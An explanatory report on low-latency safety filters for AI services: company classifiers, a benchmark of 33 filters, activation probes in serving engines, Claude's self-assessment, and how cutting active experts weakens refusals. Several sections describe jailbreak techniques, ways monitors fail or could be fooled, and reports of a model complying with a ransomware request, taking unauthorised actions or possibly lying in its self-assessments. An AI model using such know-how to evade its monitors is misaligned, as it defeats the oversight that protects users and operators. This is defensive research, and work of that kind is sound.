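Before Airbnb publishes certain content, a classifier checks whether it breaks the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency. The classifier runs thousands of times a minute and has to return a score within 200 ms. False alarms are harmful because they keep legitimate content off the site.

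*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes how Airbnb fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a small open model with 2 billion effective parameters, by training it further on hundreds of thousands of the company's own examples of the task. Airbnb then compared the fine-tuned model with larger models on 10,000 examples it had kept out of training, some of which counted more than others.

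Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, about the same as the best commercial models' scores. Its median response time was 35 ms, and 99% of responses arrived within about 85 ms. Even at a low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had median times of about 900 ms and 99th-percentile times of several seconds. More reasoning did not noticeably improve their accuracy.

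These results came from a prompt of about 400 words. Airbnb also tried a 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms. The longer prompt raised the large commercial models' scores by one to three points, but made them slower and more expensive. Models fast enough to meet the limit gained little and stayed well behind the fine-tuned one.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage in this test because it had presumably learned from labels that Airbnb produced in the same way as the test labels. This suits Airbnb, which wants a filter that applies the policy as the company itself would. But the result is little evidence of how well the model would enforce anyone else's rules.

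The saving in the title depends on volume. A rented GPU can handle thousands of these checks a minute and costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Commercial models are billed by the token, so their cost rises with every request. At Airbnb's volume, the frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the GPU, but below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute they were cheaper. The comparison covers only the cost of running the models, not of collecting labels and training.

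### Using a score to choose between errors

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Airbnb turns these probabilities into a score instead of waiting for a written verdict. It can then block everything that scores above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

F1 hides this choice because it combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the policy) with recall (the share of violations caught):

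F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88. It would catch 480 of every 500 violations and block about 105 legitimate items. A hypothetical filter with a precision of 0.925 and a recall of 0.88 would have almost the same F1, 0.90, but it would catch 440 of the 500 violations and block about 36 legitimate items. Airbnb might well prefer the second filter, given how much it dislikes false alarms.

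With a score, Airbnb can move between such settings by changing one number. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, so Airbnb would have to rewrite the prompt and test it again, without knowing in advance how much the errors would change. Some commercial models return a probability. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, was the most accurate ready-made model that answered in under 100 ms, but it cost nearly five times as much as the GPU.

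### DoorDash's filter for chat messages

DoorDash, a food delivery company, checks messages between customers and its couriers (Dashers). DoorDash says verbal abuse is its most common type of safety incident. Pereira put the volume at more than 4 million chat messages a day in *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk about the system.

Some of the company's business staff first suggested asking a large language model about every message. The engineers rejected the idea because each call would have taken 2 to 10 seconds on average and the company would have paid for 4 million calls a day.

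*SafeChat*, an earlier post on DoorDash's engineering blog (Pereira, 2025), describes the first version as a cascade of three models. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, inexpensive language model checked the rest and left only 0.2% for a slower, more precise one. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train a small classifier of its own to replace the first two models.

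The two accounts give different figures for the newer system. In the 2025 post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages without the large model and usually responds in under 300 ms. In the 2026 talk, its target is under 100 ms for 90% of messages, and "less than 10%" go to the large model. At 4 million messages a day, the large model would receive 8,000 calls at 0.2% and 400,000 at 10%.

Pereira also said in the talk that a low single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. If that was at least 1% and only 0.2% reached the large model, most unsafe messages would have got through. The figures must therefore come from different settings or different definitions of "unsafe".

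DoorDash's limit is less strict than Airbnb's. According to the 2025 post, a message that the classifier flags can wait up to three seconds for the large model. Pereira considers this acceptable because the delay affects only messages that might be unsafe.

The large model also returns scores, and the 2025 version rated each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. Pereira pointed out that a score can be adjusted, unlike a yes-or-no flag. DoorDash censors a swear word but delivers the rest of the message. It blocks messages that contain insults or threats, and after a threat it also offers the recipient a free cancellation. In the most serious cases, DoorDash cancels the order itself and warns the offender.

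DoorDash found that abusive messages written in abbreviations were getting through. The large model might have understood them, but it never received them because the classifier had marked them as safe. Pereira had to collect examples and retrain the classifier, which was in its ninth version by the time of the talk. DoorDash usually learned of such gaps when a complaint reached its safety staff.

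Phone calls are harder to protect because the other person hears a sentence before the system has transcribed and analysed it. DoorDash can then only end the call or cancel the order. If the chat classifier's servers fail, the company keeps checking messages by switching to a slower outside service, whereas messages can go unchecked when Azure's filter is down.

### What the drop in incidents measures

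Incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50% after DoorDash introduced SafeChat. The 2025 post gives the same figure for incidents of low and medium severity, and neither account gives a figure for severe incidents. This measure has an advantage over a test score because it counts incidents during real deliveries. But it compares incidents before and after the launch, with no control group, so other changes at the time may have contributed to the drop.

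Even if SafeChat caused the whole drop, both the filter and the actions that follow a flag would have contributed. Couriers can leave a delivery without penalty, the system can cut off contact between two people, and human reviewers can suspend repeat offenders. Warnings and suspensions might prevent abuse in later deliveries even if the filter missed some abuse.

We also can't conclude from the drop that the small classifier protects people better than the models it replaced, because DoorDash measured the change from a launch that used the three-model version. The classifier's clearest benefits are speed and lower cost. Pereira doesn't report how often the system wrongly blocks messages, so we can't tell how much harmless conversation it interrupts.

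### An independent comparison of 33 filters

Companies without their own labelled data have to choose among existing filters, often relying on tests by the companies that sell them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports an independent test in which simply asking a leading general model whether a request was harmful worked better than commercial filters. Its successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), also measured delay and cost, and its results were more mixed. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its authors works for a company that sells filters.

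The main test for direct requests has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. A similar test uses complete exchanges. For jailbreaks, the researchers disguised requests in 13 ways, including codes, role play and translation into less common languages, and added attacks from other collections. They used two public datasets to test prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Specialised filters received text in their usual format, while every general model got the same short instruction to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.

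| Test | System | Kind | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| Direct requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Direct requests | GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| Direct requests | Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s |
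| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s |

On direct requests, the best specialised filters matched the best general models and were much faster. The median specialised filter took about a fifth as long as the median general model. Part of that gap came from network delay, which affected only the models that the researchers called over the internet. Among those models, specialised filters were still about three times as fast. Not all specialised filters were accurate, however. ShieldGemma-2B answered in 0.03 seconds but caught only 18.3% of harmful requests.

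Which kind costs less depends on traffic, as at Airbnb. Checking 1,000 direct requests with Qwen3Guard cost $0.129 when the GPU handled one at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b through a commercial service. The cost fell to $0.004 on a busy GPU that processed up to 512 requests together. However, requests in a large batch wait for one another, so a company can't assume it will get both that price and the 0.19-second response. Waibl and colleagues described specialised filters as about ten times cheaper in an earlier version of their paper, but concluded in the revised version that cost depends more on how a company runs the model.

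### Why jailbreaks need more than a small filter

General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Each of the five specialised detectors flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests put into jailbreak form. The detectors seem to react to the form of an attack whether or not the request inside it is harmful. A company might want to block everything in jailbreak form, since ordinary users rarely write that way, and it would then consider many of these flags correct. But Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of harmless requests that were asked directly.

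None of the tested systems would have been a good jailbreak filter for a company with Airbnb's 200 ms limit. The fastest general model averaged 440 ms, and the detectors that met the limit raised too many false alarms. Newer general models may not solve this soon, since GPT-6.1 Sol still took about 900 ms in Airbnb's test. The best filters for direct requests, such as Qwen3Guard, might have handled jailbreaks better than the dedicated detectors, but Waibl and colleagues tested most specialised filters only on the task they were built for.

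Some attacks defeated nearly all the systems. When the researchers drew the letters of requests out of keyboard symbols, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. The other two also flagged most of the harmless requests in that form.

Prompt injection is an exception to the pattern, since PIGuard was fast, caught most attacks and raised few false alarms. The general models were at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked them to look for harm, and an instruction to ignore the preceding text may be an attack without being harmful in itself. The two datasets were also public, so developers may have trained their detectors on similar examples.

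### How far the benchmark can guide a choice

BELLS-O leaves out borderline requests, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. It counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful, and without borderline requests in the test, this strict setting produced no false alarms. Treating "controversial" as safe would have lowered the share of harmful requests caught from 94.9% to 82.3%. A company using the filter on real traffic would have to weigh the extra harmful requests the strict setting catches against more blocked conversations.

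The sample is also small for such large services. A filter that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag up to 1.3% of harmless messages, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At DoorDash's volume, that would be about 52,000 false alarms a day. A company still needs to test a filter on its own traffic before letting it block anything.

The general models' results depended on the prompt. In a separate trial, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. The way the researchers built the dataset also affected results. A small Mistral model first caught 97% of harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had written. After the researchers paraphrased those requests to remove traces of their origin, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

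BELLS-O uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, so it does not measure how a filter holds up against someone who keeps changing an attack until it works. It also leaves out attacks spread over several messages. A small filter trained on past examples is probably most vulnerable to these methods. DoorDash can wait for a complaint to learn about a new form of insult and then retrain its classifier, but a company trying to stop instructions for a weapon can't wait for a harmful case. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that change from week to week, even without an attacker. Such tasks are also the main use of OpenAI's policy-reading reviewers.

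A cascade might let a company use a fast filter against jailbreaks without accepting all its false alarms. Suppose Lakera Guard checked every request and sent those it flagged to GPT-5.2 for the final decision. If the two systems' errors were independent, the pair would catch about 86% of the benchmark's jailbreaks. About a fifth of harmless direct requests would go to GPT-5.2, so the average wait for all harmless direct requests would be roughly 0.42 seconds instead of just over a second. But the flagged ones would each wait about 1.25 seconds, which DoorDash's rules would allow but Airbnb's wouldn't.

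## Reusing the model's own computation: guards in the serving engine and Claude's self-assessment

No system in the BELLS-O benchmark could judge jailbreaks both accurately and within Airbnb's 200 ms limit. This is partly because a separate filter has to read the whole conversation from the beginning, although the model it protects has just done so. A provider can avoid this duplication either by reading the model's activations while the model writes, or by having the model assess the conversation afterwards, while it is still in the KV cache.

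### How a tiny check can slow a server down

A linear probe needs very little arithmetic compared with the model whose activations it reads. But getting those activations to the probe can take far longer than the arithmetic, because doing so can interfere with the methods that serving software uses to keep a graphics processor (GPU) busy.

A model performs many small operations for every token. If the server's main processor (CPU) had to send them to the GPU one at a time, the GPU would often sit idle. Serving engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, therefore record the whole sequence of operations once and replay it for every token. Engineers call the recording a CUDA graph, after CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs.

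Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a short piece of Python code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. A replay runs no Python, so an engineer who wants to use a hook has to turn the recording off. Running the safety rules on the CPU causes a different delay, because the GPU has to wait for the CPU to handle the activations.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured how each of these choices affects throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second across all users. They compared these choices with their own framework, LMSM, on models with about 4 billion parameters.

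| How the check runs | Share of normal throughput kept |
|---|---|
| LMSM, with vLLM's usual optimisations on | at least 96.4% |
| No check, but with the settings that rules on the CPU require | 81% to 85% |
| Python hook, with recording off | 35% to 49% |
| Transcoder features computed on the CPU, 128 requests at once | 22% |
| Sparse autoencoder features computed on the CPU, 128 requests at once | 17% |

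Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are research tools that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, many of which each respond to one concept. The CPU settings turn off four optimisations, including the reuse of stored results for prompts that begin with the same text.

A provider would need about 4% more GPUs to serve the same number of users with LMSM, and two to three times as many with a Python hook, even if both ran the same probe. The amount of arithmetic in a probe therefore doesn't predict its compute overhead well.

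### Recording the check together with the model

LMSM makes the check part of the recording. After vLLM loads the model, LMSM changes one layer so that the layer copies its activations and the current step number to a fixed place in GPU memory. The copies are ordinary GPU operations, so vLLM records them and repeats them at every replay.

A small GPU program then updates the evidence for each request and applies the operator's rules. It stops a reply by forcing the next token to be the end-of-text token. The CPU only keeps the records, and does so after the next step has started, so the GPU doesn't wait for it.

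LMSM also computes only the features that the rules use. One set of rules used 15 of a transcoder's 163,840 features. The amount of computation stays almost constant as the protected model grows, so the relative overhead falls. On models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the server kept 98.6% to 99.4% of its throughput.

These percentages compare LMSM with vLLM's default settings. LMSM doesn't yet support splitting one model across several GPUs or speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens for the model to check at once. An operator who depends on either feature would have to give it up to use LMSM, and might lose much more than 4%.

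### Keeping one user's evidence out of another user's request

At each step, a busy server advances all active requests together, as rows in a batch. When a request finishes, the server gives its row to a new request. A check that reads activations therefore has to track which request each row belongs to.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found no mix-ups in 37,488 runs when LMSM stored evidence under each request's identifier, as it normally does. They then stored the evidence by row and stopped clearing it between requests, without changing the probes or the rules. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the server released 878 replies to prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, that LMSM had refused. Testing the same probes one request at a time would not have revealed this fault.

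The step number protects against another silent failure. If an optimisation skips the copying, the step number in memory is out of date, and LMSM refuses the affected requests. In tests where researchers stopped LMSM from capturing the activations of 384 requests, it refused all of them.

LMSM also makes a check inside the model easier to replace. It borrows its structure from Linux Security Modules, a Linux framework that lets different security policies use the same checkpoints. The researchers replaced their probes with a transcoder without changing how LMSM tracked requests, ran rules or released text. A new model still needs new probes or features and new thresholds, but engineers don't have to rebuild the connection to the serving engine.

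### How well the probes worked, and how long users would wait

A 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 39.4% of HarmBench prompts without probes and 3.3% with a set of probes that judged each reply once, after 64 tokens. The probes were not trained on HarmBench. When a second, stricter model graded the answers, the rates were 50.1% and 8.4%, so the size of the reduction is better established than the number of harmful answers left. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, false refusals rose from 2 (0.8%) to about 8 (3.1%).

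The researchers also compared the probes with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that read each finished reply. This time WildGuard judged the results, so that Llama Guard wouldn't be judging itself.

| Check | Harmful replies released, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Probes through LMSM | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

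Running the probes and Llama Guard together took barely longer than running Llama Guard alone, because whenever the probes stopped a reply, Llama Guard had only a short standard refusal to check. An operator that already runs a separate guard could therefore add the probes with very little added delay, although the probes would cause most of the false refusals.

None of these figures measures how long a user waits for the first word. In the tests, LMSM held back each reply until the model had finished writing it. With the earlier example's 300 ms start and 50 tokens a second, a user would wait about 10.3 seconds to see any of a 500-token reply. An operator could start showing text once the check at token 64 had passed, which would shorten the wait to about 1.6 seconds but leave everything after token 64 unchecked.

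Another version checked the reply at every token and acted much sooner, after a median of 14 tokens. It suits streaming better, but it let through more harmful HarmBench replies (5.5%) and refused more harmless prompts (5.2%).

The tests used single messages and existing collections of attacks. Nobody tried to design prompts to evade these probes, so the results are weaker evidence about determined attackers than those from Anthropic's paid red-teaming.

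### PGuard: less scoring and less waiting

Alibaba's AAIG team designed its guard for much larger models. *PGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads activations from several layers and adjusts the weight of each layer at each token. It runs in SGLang, another serving engine, and works with models split across several GPUs. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it made requests take 0.82% to 2.26% longer.

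The simplest version of PGuard judges each token separately. The others keep a memory of the text so far, either as a set of running averages or in a small recurrent network, which updates its memory at each token. The versions with memory were generally more accurate but slower. Alibaba reduced their overhead in three main ways.

The first was to update the memory at every token but calculate a risk score only at selected ones. In Alibaba's accuracy tests, PGuard gave a score every 10 tokens. This avoids nine out of ten scoring calculations, but up to nine tokens can go by before the next score, or about 0.2 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. SGLang had recorded the model and the guard as one sequence, so every replay would have run the scoring anyway. Alibaba split the recording in two and replays the scoring part only when needed.

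The second change concerned the prompt, which caused most of PGuard's delay. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but a running average normally has to take them in order, because each value depends on the one before:

new average = α × current activation + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α sets how quickly older tokens lose influence. If α is 0.5, the average starts at 0 and the activations are 4, 8 and 2, the averages are 2, 5 and 3.5. But the last value can also come straight from the activations:

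0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.125 × 4 = 3.5

The weights are known in advance, so the GPU can calculate the averages for a whole block of the prompt with one matrix multiplication. The last average in each block becomes the starting point for the next block. Every token of the prompt still contributes to the averages, including those PGuard doesn't score.

Alibaba's third change was to stop the GPU from waiting for the CPU. The memory stays on the GPU, and the system copies the scores to the CPU in the background. The CPU reads them when SGLang would have paused to exchange data anyway. Alibaba also merged small calculations, so nine classifiers for different kinds of risk need two matrix multiplications instead of eighteen.

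PGuard sends its scores with the reply, and the application decides how to act on them. The prompt's score is ready before the reply begins, so the application can use it to block a request. During the reply, PGuard can score a token only after the model has processed it, one step after choosing it. An application that checked every token before showing it would have to lag about one token behind, and it would lose most of the saving from selective scoring because every token would be scored.

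### PGuard's accuracy and false alarms

Alibaba compared PGuard with separate guard models on public collections of prompts and replies. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Guard | Type | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B, recurrent version | Reads activations | 0.836 | 0.860 |
| NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B | Reads activations | 0.791 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | Separate model | 0.834 | 0.830 |
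| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Separate model | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Separate model | 0.833 | 0.881 |

PGuard roughly matched the separate guards on prompts but fell short of the best one on replies. YuFeng-XGuard also did better on jailbreaks, averaging 0.972 against 0.946 for the best version of PGuard. On questions about cyberattacks and weapons, the simplest version of PGuard, which has no memory, scored highest of all the guards at 0.833, so keeping a memory doesn't help with every kind of risk.

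These scores come from protected models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whereas the 0.82% to 2.26% delay comes from one with 122 billion. If PGuard's overhead follows the same pattern as LMSM's, it would make up a larger share of the computation on the smaller models in the table.

PGuard raises too many false alarms to block prompts on its own in most products. Depending on the version, it flagged an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of the harmless prompts in datasets of ordinary use. At those rates, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 37,000 to 51,000 of them. Both versions of Qwen3Guard flagged even more of these prompts, so reading activations isn't the cause of the false alarms.

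Alibaba suggests a cascade that sends whatever PGuard flags to a separate reasoning guard. If PGuard flagged 5% of traffic and the reasoning guard used as much computation as the one in the earlier cascade example, the two guards together would add about 3% to computation, counting PGuard's delay as computation.

Of the harmful replies PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This figure excludes the replies it missed and comes from a test in which PGuard scored every token. Scoring only selected tokens would catch some replies slightly later.

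### A fast probe that learned a shortcut

A probe can run quickly and score well in tests without learning to recognise danger. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied probes on models that read images and text together. In their example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if it shows spoiled food. Asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless, so a good check has to consider both the photograph and the request.

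The probe took 0.234 ms per request. A separate safety pass, in which the model read the image and request again with safety instructions, took 95.82 ms, about 410 times as long. In another test, the probe added 0.36% to the 68 ms that the model needed to process an image and a prompt.

The probes were much less reliable when tested on a different benchmark from the one they were trained on. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. Changing the threshold can't repair such a probe, because it no longer reliably ranks harmful requests above harmless ones.

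The benchmarks were part of the problem. In one of them, MSSBench, each of the 578 images had the same label whatever the request, so a probe could do well by recognising the images. In another, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless items perfectly using only the colours in the images. When the researchers paired harmless and harmful requests with the same photographs, a probe given a grey rectangle in place of each photograph still reached an AUROC of 0.96, because the wording of the requests was enough to tell them apart.

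They then built a test without these shortcuts. Each group paired two scenes, one safe and one dangerous, with two requests, one to describe the scene and one to act, so that only one of the four combinations was harmful. A rule based on the image or the text alone could identify the harmful combination in at most half the groups. Probes trained for this test identified it in 95.8% of groups on one model and 93.0% on another. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, and the failures elsewhere came largely from the cues the probes had learned from their training examples.

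Probes on text can carry over better to new data, as LMSM's did when they reduced harmful answers on HarmBench without having been trained on it. But developers can't assume this, so they have to test a fast probe on material from a different source before relying on it. For images, that means new pictures as well as new questions.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic also reuses the KV cache to check conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method the company has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence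 explanation.

Claude has already processed the conversation, so the only extra work is reading the instruction and writing a brief answer. The answer takes about ten tokens, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026), a Chinese report on the method, though a full sentence of explanation presumably takes more. In a hypothetical conversation with 10,000 tokens of history and a 500-token reply, a separate model would have to read all 10,500 tokens, while Claude would have to write only about ten more, or 2% of the reply's length. On real traffic, Anthropic measured that computation increased by less than 2%.

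The instruction can be short because Claude learned the rules in training. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. Many of the example conversations contained harmful requests, so Anthropic trained Claude only on the assessments, since training on the conversations might have taught it to produce the harmful content. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments that had the right format, identified the harm correctly, and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

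This arrangement makes the rules harder to change. Anthropic can retrain a separate classifier within weeks, as it did for Fable 5, but training Claude takes far longer. Anthropic can make some changes in the instruction instead, such as adding a note that a customer has permission to look for vulnerabilities in a particular program. Claude then stops flagging that work but still flags attacks on other targets.

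On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, following written instructions, labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger model, so they don't count harm that both models missed.

Claude also recognised kinds of misuse missing from its assessment training. When Anthropic removed all examples of financial fraud, Claude still caught at least 80% of it, according to 凤凰网. But the method needs a capable model. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest flagged about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate. A company that runs a small model to save money would gain little from having it assess itself.

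### Why the assessment comes after the reply

Self-assessment happens after the reply, so the user already has the answer by the time Claude flags the conversation. A service could hold the reply until the assessment was ready, but it could no longer stream the reply as Claude wrote it.

Using self-assessment as a live block also wouldn't stop most attackers. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested this, the success rate of attacks fell only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked knows that something in the request triggered it and can reword the request until it works. If the assessment stays hidden, the attacker gets no such clue and may keep using the same account.

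The hidden check also makes false alarms less harmful, because a flag doesn't interrupt anyone. In the earlier example of a service with a thousand harmful requests among a million, self-assessment would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. People couldn't review all of these, so every night Anthropic groups the flags by customer and refers accounts with several serious flags in a day for review.

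Grouping removes many chance errors. If each harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of a flag, someone with ten harmless conversations in a day would get two or more flags only 0.4% of the time. Someone with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least two. In practice, though, errors are not independent. A security researcher may do similar, legitimate work all day and collect many flags, so the notes about permission are useful.

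According to 凤凰网, self-assessment led Anthropic to more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also helped the company find a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals gain a victim's trust before stealing their money. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that the method revealed some large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. These cases show that it adds something to Anthropic's separate classifiers, but it found the API customer's violations only after they had happened.

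Users don't see the assessments. Anthropic's announcement came about four months after the checks began. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), a more sensational report, describes angry replies to it. One user argued that people should decide for themselves what is moral.

### Can a model that was misled judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the main objection to self-assessment. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help, the same model then has to judge the conversation with the jailbreak still in its context. A separate moderation model may understand less, but the jailbreak that persuaded Claude has not influenced it. Self-assessment also can't pass the test for independent checkers that Koopman and colleagues proposed, which assumes that the system being checked is malicious, because Claude is both that system and the checker.

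An example Anthropic published suggests that a model can be persuaded to help and still recognise the harm. As 凤凰网 describes it, a user claimed to be running a security exercise and asked for a program to encrypt folders. The user then asked Claude to make the program delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers on the network. Claude supplied the code, but in the hidden assessment it classified the conversation as ransomware, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the conversation the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refused a harmful request and gave the conversation a priority of 5.

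Older models showed the same inconsistency. Mariaccia and colleagues found in 2025 that models often answered requests that they correctly identified as harmful when asked to judge them, at rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 and over 50% for Mistral Large. Deciding whether to help and judging whether a request is harmful are different tasks, and a jailbreak that works on the first doesn't necessarily work on the second.

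The 78% is weaker evidence than it seems because Claude also assesses conversations in which it refused, and in those it was not misled. A better test of the objection would be the share of harmful conversations that Claude flags after complying.

The live-blocking test comes closer and gives the objection some support. The block stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so attackers who could keep trying often found prompts that got past both Claude's refusals and its assessment. Keeping the assessment hidden makes this harder, but now that Anthropic has described the method, an attacker could instruct Claude in a prompt to rate the conversation as harmless. The attacker wouldn't see whether this had worked, though an account ban would suggest it hadn't.

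O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't bypass by what it says. Anthropic also treats self-assessment as one of several layers, alongside probes and separate classifiers that can stop a reply. Those separate checks matter even more if the danger comes from the model rather than the user. Self-assessment has recorded cases of Claude taking actions a user had not authorised, but 凤凰网 notes that a model able to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its assessments.

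## When making a model faster makes it less safe: reducing active experts

LMSM and PGuard add a safety check to a finished model and try to slow it down as little as possible. In other cases, a developer first trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and an operator later changes it to use less memory or computing power. If the operator then tests only the model's abilities, they may not notice that it has become less safe.

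*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common speed-up made several mixture-of-experts models less safe. In one model, changing a single setting raised the share of harmful requests it answered under a jailbreak from 46.6% to 65.0%, while its score on a standard knowledge test fell by less than a point. The paper also describes a remedy that keeps most of the extra speed.

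### How running fewer experts saves time

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen1.5-MoE picks 4 of 60, and the much newer Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896. The router also gives each chosen expert a weight, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to these weights.

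An operator can speed up such a model by making the router pick fewer experts. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*. With about two thirds of the usual number of experts, the models kept 98.8% of their performance on average, and the ones they timed ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. The eleven benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, but not refusal.

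Using fewer experts saves time mostly by reducing memory access. At each decode step, the GPU reads the weights of every expert that at least one request in the batch needs. With eight requests in a batch, reducing the experts per token in Qwen1.5-MoE from four to three lowered the average number read in each layer per step from 22.1 to 17.8 and made decoding 16% faster. With 128 requests, the batch needed nearly all 60 experts either way, and decoding became only 1% faster.

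Potraghloo and colleagues timed six models and found that keeping about two thirds of the experts made decoding 15% to 28% faster at a batch size of eight. A reply that normally takes 10 seconds to generate would take 7.8 to 8.7 seconds.

### Refusals fell while test scores held

The researchers gave nine models 472 harmful requests from two public collections, both on their own and inside published jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or harmless. The table shows the results for a jailbreak that discourages refusal, and the changes in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems.

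| Model | Experts kept | Harmful replies, all experts | Harmful replies, fewer experts | MMLU change (points) | GSM8K change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | 65.0% | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | 33.7% | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | 50.2% | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2-57B | 6 of 8 | 45.3% | 47.7% | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | 42.6% | −1.6 | −2.6 |
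| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.5% | 36.9% | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | 5.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | 5.7% | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | 81.6% | −0.8 | −2.7 |

Only the first three increases are statistically significant, and Qwen3-30B and Moonlight-16B became safer. The test scores do not show which models became less safe. Qwen1.5-MoE had by far the largest rise in harmful replies but one of the smallest losses on MMLU. DeepSeek-MoE-16B lost the most on GSM8K and became no more harmful.

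A simple refusal test could also miss the problem. Qwen1.5-MoE refused 97.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which don't use jailbreaks, with all its experts and 95.5% with fewer. When the researchers presented their own 472 requests plainly, the model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of them whether it used all its experts or fewer.

Human reviewers confirmed the largest effect, on Qwen1.5-MoE, but found a rise of 13.6 points instead of 18.4 when counting only clearly harmful replies. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found a rise of 2.5 points, which could be chance, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

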